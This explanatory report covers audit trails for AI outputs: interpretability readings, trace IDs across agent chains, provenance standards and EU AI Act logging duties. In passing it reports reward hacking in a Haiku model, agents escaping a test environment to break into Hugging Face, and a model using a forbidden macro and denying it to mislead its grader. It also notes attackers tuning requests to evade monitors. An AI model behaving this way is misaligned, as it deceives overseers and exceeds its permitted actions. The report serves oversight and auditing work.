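
Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found "good transfer" of their text tools between fine-tuned versions, but they give no figures and say they did not study the question carefully. Another of their experiments suggests a risk for dictionaries. They examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of the system that scored its answers, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The model had learned about these biases from documents describing a fictitious Oxford study.

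A dictionary trained on general text had features for individual habits, such as the one involving chocolate, but none for the idea that connected them. It didn't reliably help AI agents identify the cause. A text tool trained on the same text did help, and its output sometimes named the Oxford study. Unlike the dictionary, the text tool started as a copy of the altered model, so it had the model's knowledge of the study. The layer also mattered, because the output of a text tool at a later layer mentioned particular biases but never the general idea.

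An old dictionary could therefore give the vendor correct readings for ordinary contract terms but miss whatever the extra training changed. The vendor should retest the dictionary after each update, and the record should name both the model version used to make the dictionary and the version that wrote the summary.

### Closed models

For an open model, the lawyer's expert could check the finding by running the same prompt and applying the same dictionary. Anthropic has released software that makes attribution graphs for popular open-weight models. Nobody outside Anthropic can run this kind of check on Claude, because it requires the model's weights. If the vendor rented the model through an API, it couldn't run the check either. It could only pass on a signed reading from its supplier, which the lawyer would have to take on trust.

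Proofs of inference might eventually help. Activations are intermediate results of the calculation that produces the answer, so a proof could in principle cover both. The provider would also have to commit to a dictionary in advance. Otherwise it could pick one that gave a convenient reading.

Outside investigators can have access to a company's offices but not to the model they are investigating. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), they relied on about 1,300 transcripts and could not query the main model, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own researchers. Henry found no mention of activations in METR's 91-page report or OpenAI's account.

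The investigators could have examined stored activations without running the model, but the files would be large. If an activation has 5,000 numbers of two bytes each, 10,000 tokens take up 100 megabytes at a single layer. A company could save activations only for outputs that a monitor had flagged, but then it would have none for a harmless-looking summary that somebody disputed a year later.

### Who receives the readings

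Companies increasingly use these tools for their own safety work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that over the past year Anthropic's team has shifted its focus from a long-term effort to understand fully how models work to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team has put much of its recent work into investigating why Claude misbehaved, for instance in cybersecurity incidents that affected real systems. Lindsey also considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.

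One reason for the change is that outputs and written reasoning may reveal less as models improve. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explains that Google DeepMind's team had already turned from reverse-engineering whole models to more practical problems. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes, which are much simpler monitors than a text tool. They are small detectors that look for one internal signal, in this case a sign that a model is cheating to earn a reward, and are efficient enough to run while the model works.

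No major provider appears to send customers features, attribution graphs or text descriptions of activations with an answer. Customers can read selected findings in system cards. In one example, Claude Mythos Preview used a forbidden macro in a script and added a line to deny it, and readings from inside the model suggested that it meant to mislead whoever graded the task. These findings come from Anthropic's own tests, and customers can't request the same analysis of answers they receive.

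Providers have some good reasons to withhold these readings from users. An attacker who saw them could adjust his requests until the monitor stopped reacting, and ordinary users could easily believe a false description. A provider could still show a stored reading to an auditor, as it could with the full text of a model's reasoning. The auditor would need the complete record, including the tool's known error rate, and should treat the reading as a lead to check against the prompt and the source documents.

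## Records of work passed between AI agents and tools

An AI agent is a program in which a model plans a task and carries it out step by step, often by calling other companies' software. One decision can then depend on several programs that pass text to each other without anyone reading it on the way.

Suppose a building company, A, screens job applications with an agent it built itself. In September 2026 a woman applies to be a crane operator and uploads a scan of her certificate. A's agent sends the scan to a certificate-checking tool run by another company, B. The tool passes it to B's own model, which reads the expiry date. The answer changes on its way back to A:

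| Written by | Text |
|---|---|
| B's model | The certificate appears to have expired in March 2026, but the last digit is blurred and may be an 8. |
| B's tool | Status: expired. Date: March 2026. |
| A's agent | The applicant has no valid crane certificate. |

A recruiter reads the last line and rejects her, although her certificate is valid until March 2028. She complains, and an auditor at A has to find out what went wrong.

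### A trace ID in the request

Programmers can follow a request through several programs by giving all its log entries the same identifier. The linked set of entries is called a trace. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021) standardises how one program passes the identifier to the next, in a header, which is a line of text that software sends along with a request. A's agent might send B this one:

`traceparent: 00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

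The hyphens separate four parts:

| Part | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 00 | The version of the header format |
| Trace ID | 4bf9…4736 | The whole task, at both companies |
| Parent ID | 00f0…02b7 | The step at A that sent this request |
| Flags | 01 | A may have recorded its part of the trace |

B's tool keeps the trace ID, but puts its own step's ID in place of the parent ID before it calls B's model. The log entries then form a chain:

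| Kept by | Step | ID | Parent ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agent screens the application | 53ce… | None |
| A | Agent calls B's tool | 00f0… | 53ce… |
| B | Tool checks the certificate | b7ad… | 00f0… |
| B | Tool calls B's model | b9c7… | b7ad… |

Anyone with all four log entries could put them in order, but each company writes its entries to its own store. Only the header passes between the companies, and W3C forbids them to put personal or other sensitive data in it.

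### What the auditor at A can reconstruct

The auditor can open the first two entries. They show when the agent called B's tool and, if A logs the content of its calls, that the tool returned "expired" and the agent turned this into "no valid crane certificate". He can't see B's entries, so as far as he can tell, B simply supplied a wrong fact. He doesn't know that the tool used a model, which version it was, or that the model's answer about the date was uncertain.

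The trace ID does let the auditor give B one identifier to look up, so B doesn't have to search for every scan that arrived at about that time. But W3C allows a company to restart a trace with a new ID, for instance to stop outsiders from linking its requests. If B does this, it can't match the auditor's ID to its own records unless it stored both IDs.

B may also have kept no entry, because many companies record only a sample of their traffic. If A and B each kept one trace in ten, chosen independently, only one in a hundred would be complete. The flag in the header reduces this problem by letting B's software record the same requests as A's, but W3C treats the flag as a recommendation, so B can ignore it.

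The header also has no signature, so anyone can send B a request with a copied trace ID. W3C warns that attackers could use forged IDs to make monitoring data useless. A matching ID is a good reason to examine an entry but doesn't prove that the entry belongs to the task.

### OpenTelemetry's fields for model calls

If B hands over its entries, A's software still has to interpret them. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for logs and traces. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives standard names to the facts about a model call, including these:

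| Field | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| gen_ai.provider.name | The model's provider | Required |
| gen_ai.request.model | The model requested | Required if available |
| gen_ai.response.model | The model that answered | Recommended |
| gen_ai.request.temperature | The temperature setting | Recommended |
| gen_ai.system_instructions | The system prompt | Opt-in |
| gen_ai.input.messages | The conversation so far, with tool calls and their results | Opt-in |
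| gen_ai.output.messages | The model's answer | Opt-in |

The database company Greptime (2026) points out that a program may request gpt-4o and get an answer from gpt-4o-2024-08-06. Only the second name identifies a version, but the field that records it is the optional one. The recorded provider name is also only the logging software's best guess, because many companies offer other firms' models through OpenAI's API format.

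Each use of a tool can have its own log entry. Recording the text of prompts and answers is opt-in because it often contains personal data. With the default settings, B's log could show that a certain model wrote 25 tokens in two seconds, but not that those tokens included a warning about a blurred digit.

The conventions are unfinished. OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and still labels them "Development". *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that they had no official release there as of August 21. Field names have already changed; for example, gen_ai.system is now gen_ai.provider.name. OpenTelemetry tells the makers of existing logging software to keep using the old names by default, which keeps their customers' charts working. As a result, A and B can both follow the instructions and still produce logs that don't match.

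Other software began with its own field names. A module for the website system Drupal logged each model call under "provider", "operation_type" and "model". Drupal's *Align ai_observability OTel emission to GenAI semantic conventions* proposes writing the old and new names side by side for a while. That works well for one program, but two companies exchanging records would also need to tell each other which version of the conventions they use.

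Wang adds that two teams can both produce valid OpenTelemetry data and still mean different things by "model call". If B's tool sends a blurred scan to the model three times before getting a readable answer, B might log one call or three.

### What the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent carry

A's agent could reach B's tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. Under the July 28, 2026 revision of MCP, a tool's server should identify itself in every result (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A can therefore store the name and version of B's server with each answer, which identifies B's tool but not the model behind it.

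The revision also gives the trace ID fixed names in the `_meta` field of MCP messages, according to the Model Context Protocol blog (2026). Traces would break if some developers wrote "traceparent" and others "io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent", according to the accepted proposal from Model Context Protocol. Developers still have to pass the ID on, because the two sides of an MCP connection produce separate traces by default, according to *MCP Tracing*, a guide from Langfuse, which makes tracing software.

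If B offered a whole agent instead of a tool, the companies might use Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for agents that give each other work. An article from the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry group, lists A2A's four main objects: a card that describes the agent, a task with an ID and a history, the messages, and the finished product. The other agent's model, tools, memory and plan stay hidden by design. B can digitally sign its agent's card, as another of the foundation's articles shows. The signature protects the agent's description but doesn't show which model did a particular task.

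*A2A Extensions* (Stephens, Bu and colleagues, 2025), a post on Google's developer blog, describes an optional traceability extension that lets an agent return a log of every tool and agent it called. If one of those agents also supports the extension, its own log can be included in the first. Agent A would then learn about some of the steps inside agent B, though not necessarily the model version or the prompt.

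The software company aion has an A2A extension that is also called Traceability but works in almost the opposite way. It sends the trace ID forward and requires servers not to return any trace data, because engineers are supposed to match the entries in a shared logging system, which A and B don't have. A contract that only required B to support "A2A traceability" could therefore leave the auditor with no trace data from B, so it should give the web address that identifies the extension.

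### PROV-AGENT and the metal printer

Traces mainly record which program called which and how long each step took. An auditor may also want to know which later results depended on a bad answer. In *PROV-AGENT*, Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) object that agent software usually stores prompts and responses separately from the rest of a workflow, so nobody can see what they later affected.

PROV-AGENT extends W3C PROV, the standard behind the loan demonstrator's graphs, with these types:

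| Type | What it records | Main link |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent | The agent's identity | Associated with each tool it runs |
| Agent tool | One run of a tool | Informed by model calls |
| Model invocation | One call to a model | Used a prompt and a model |
| Model | Name, provider and settings | Used by a model call |
| Prompt | The text sent to the model | Used by a model call |
| Response | The text that came back | Attributed to the agent |

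The graph stores the agent's decision as ordinary data, like a sensor reading, so when a later step uses the decision as an input, the graph shows the link. Programmers add a one-line label to each tool's code and call the model through a wrapper, and the open-source system Flowcept automatically records the inputs and outputs while the workflow runs.

The researchers applied this to a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, where engineers are developing a control system with an AI agent. For every layer of metal:

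1. Sensors on the printer record the state of the part.
2. A physics model on a supercomputer predicts the effects of different choices for the coming layers.
3. Another program scores each choice.
4. The agent sends the scores and its earlier decision to GPT-4o, which helps it pick one.

A print can have thousands of layers, and each decision feeds into the next, so one mistake could spread through the whole part.

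Souza and colleagues show five ways to use the graph. An engineer can trace a decision back to the first sensor data, see which options and scores the agent had at layer 2, or read the prompt and response behind a surprising choice. She can also follow a decision forward to the steps it influenced, or find where a wrong value came from and where it went. She can query the graph in plain English through a chat program.

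The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was not finished, so the researchers ran the queries on a workflow that imitated the printer's. They report no figures for speed, cost or the accuracy of the chat program's answers. The trial shows that such a graph can hold the answers, but not how well the system would work during a real print.

The first implementation records only the agent's name and ID, although PROV-AGENT can also store tool versions. The sample code requests "gpt-4o", so a graph that stored only this name would not identify the model version. The query about the influence of the decision at layer 2 returns every later layer, because they all descend from that decision. The results therefore include any layers that would have come out the same after a different decision.

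To explain a choice, a record needs more than the order of events. According to *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (Alnasir, 2026), it needs at least the model version, the input, the decision rule or threshold, and the path taken. PROV-AGENT captures the options and scores, but the rule may exist only as a sentence in the prompt, and the model may not have followed it.

Oak Ridge owns both the printer and the supercomputer, so it could put all their records in one database. GPT-4o ran on another company's servers, so the graph includes the model's prompts and responses but nothing that happened on those servers. If A built a graph of the crane application, it would likewise include what B's tool received and returned, but nothing that happened inside the tool.

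### The human side of the record

A log of prompts and responses also leaves out what people did before and after. *Human–AI Interactions as First-Class Data* (Taufer, Ng and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 35 students who could use an AI assistant for some of their four programming assignments. In 37 of the 140 combinations of student and assignment, the assistant's log had no requests. Some of these students were doing well alone, and others were stuck and never asked for help. The researchers could tell them apart only from the code the students had run.

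A's log has the same gap. It can show that the recruiter accepted the agent's advice, but not whether he opened the scan first. If he had looked at it himself and also read the date as 2026, A would need clearer scans more than a better agent.

### Which version of a document the agent read

A's agent also consulted the company's hiring policy, which lists the certificates A accepts. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how this can go wrong. An agent approves a supplier under a risk threshold that the company had already replaced, because its search index held both the old and new policies. When an auditor questions the approval six months later, no record shows which version the agent read.

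ContextNest is a document store for agents. A responsible person approves each version of a document before agents can use it, and the store logs which version an agent reads. Each version also has a hash that depends on the one before:

$$h_n=H(h_{n-1},\ \text{content}_n,\ \text{author}_n,\ \text{time}_n,\ n)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function SHA-256 and $n$ is the version's place in the sequence. If someone edits version 3, its hash changes, and so do the hashes of all later versions. Someone who controlled the whole store could recalculate them all, so the auditor should keep a copy of the latest hash outside the store.

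In a 30-question test designed to trap systems into using outdated documents, answers based on ContextNest passed 97% of the time, compared with 90% to 93% for an ordinary keyword search, a difference of one or two questions. ContextNest also gave the model only about a third as much text to read.

In a second experiment, with a more useful result for auditors, the researchers repeated 50 searches on 1,060 synthetic documents. ContextNest and the keyword search returned the same documents every time, but a common type of search by meaning gave varying results for 80% of the queries. The overlap between two sets of results (the number of documents in both divided by the number in either) averaged 0.61 and fell as low as 0.21. Repeating such a search later is therefore weak evidence of what an agent read, even if no document has changed.

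ContextNest covers one organisation's documents and leaves exchange between stores to future work. So A could prove which hiring policy its agent used, but not which reference material B's model had.

### Workflow Cards

Few auditors can query a provenance database. *Workflow Cards* (2026) proposes a short summary that software generates from the records of a single run. It lists the start and end times, the code and hardware, each activity with its inputs and outputs, and the most important files. A tilde marks an optional value that was not captured. If a card for the crane application had a tilde beside B's model version, the auditor would know to ask B for that version.

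The researchers tested whether the cards help language models answer questions about a run. Two models answered 17 questions about a climate-forecasting workflow, first by querying a database whose structure they had been given, and then from a card. Their average grade, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from about 0.45 with the database to about 0.87 with the card. The same two models graded the answers, but a human expert also found a clear improvement.

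Another test used five projects in which developers had fine-tuned a model. The average grade was 0.611 with all the model, data and workflow cards, and 0.265 without the workflow card. These projects had no public workflow cards, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 invent the details of each run. The result shows that workflow cards can hold facts that model cards leave out, but it doesn't show that real cards would record those facts accurately.

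A readable card can also make a run sound more substantial than it was. The sample card describes its output file as a full week's climate forecast in 28 steps, but lists the file's size as 1,500 bytes. That is about 54 bytes per step, enough for perhaps a dozen numbers, so the file is probably a small stand-in for a demonstration. A reader would not realise this from the description alone.

### Where the doubt disappeared

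Suppose B had chosen to record the model's answers and now finds its two entries for the crane application. B's engineer sees that the model's answer mentioned the blurred digit but the tool's output did not. The tool's code had fields for a status and a date but none for doubts, so it dropped the rest of the model's sentence.

A coding agent may have written that code. Agent Trace, a draft standard that the code-editor company Cursor published in January 2026, is meant to record whether a person, an AI or both wrote each range of lines in a file. It can also record which model was involved and where to find the conversation. The engineer would use the project's version history to find the change that last touched the faulty line, then look up that change's Agent Trace record. The conversation might show that a colleague had asked for "just the status and the date".

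The link is useful only while the conversation exists and the engineer has permission to open it. Agent Trace doesn't assess code quality. Cursor published the draft without an evaluation.

A's agent then made the answer more definite by changing "expired", which described one certificate, to "no valid crane certificate", which ruled out any others she might hold. Longer chains of agents make such losses more likely. If a caveat had a 90% chance of surviving each handover, it would survive five handovers only 59% of the time ($0.9^5$). The companies could prevent this by giving B's answer a separate field for doubts and having A's software copy that field directly to the recruiter's screen, so that no model summarises it.

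### Confidential prompts and the size of the logs

B has reason not to send A the whole log entry, because the system prompt may be a trade secret and the entry contains a scan of someone's certificate. OpenTelemetry has a separate field for system instructions, so B could withhold that field and still show the model's answer. As with route receipts, B should mark what it has withheld.

B could also attach a hash of its log entry to every answer. A couldn't read the entry from the hash, but if B produced the entry in a dispute, A could check that nobody had rewritten it. B would have to include a random number in the entry so that A couldn't work out a short entry by hashing likely guesses.

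Recording everything takes a lot of space because an agent usually sends the model the whole conversation again at each step. If each of $n$ steps adds $k$ tokens, the stored prompts add up to

$$k\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

If an agent takes 40 steps and adds 1,000 tokens at each one, the final conversation is 40,000 tokens long, but a log that saves the whole conversation at every step holds 820,000. At about four bytes per token, that is 3.3 megabytes per application, or 164 gigabytes for 50,000 applications. A company could reduce this to 8 gigabytes by storing only the new text at each step. Even 164 gigabytes would fit on an ordinary laptop, so privacy is a better argument than cost for limiting what companies keep.

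### The AI Act's logging duties

The EU's AI Act treats systems that filter job applications as high-risk. Article 12 requires such systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The Act specifies minimum log contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. It does not expressly require a hiring system's log to include prompts, the model version or a trace ID.

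Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for an appropriate period of at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Since A built its agent and uses it, both duties would fall on A. They will apply from December 2, 2027, because the high-risk rules were deferred. The minimum is short for a dispute over a job, since A might already have deleted its half of the trace if the applicant complained in the seventh month.

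A doesn't control B's log, and these articles don't require B to keep any records unless B's tool itself counts as a high-risk system. Article 25 partly fills this gap by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a tool within it to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. Most free, open-source tools are exempt from this requirement.

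The Act doesn't specify what that agreement must contain, so A should negotiate it before its agent sends B any scans. A needs the right to look up an entry by its trace ID and see the model version and the model's full answer. A also needs B to keep its entries for as long as a rejected applicant can bring a claim. A national authority can demand the logs that A controls, but the Act gives the applicant only a right to an explanation, which A can't properly provide without B's entries.
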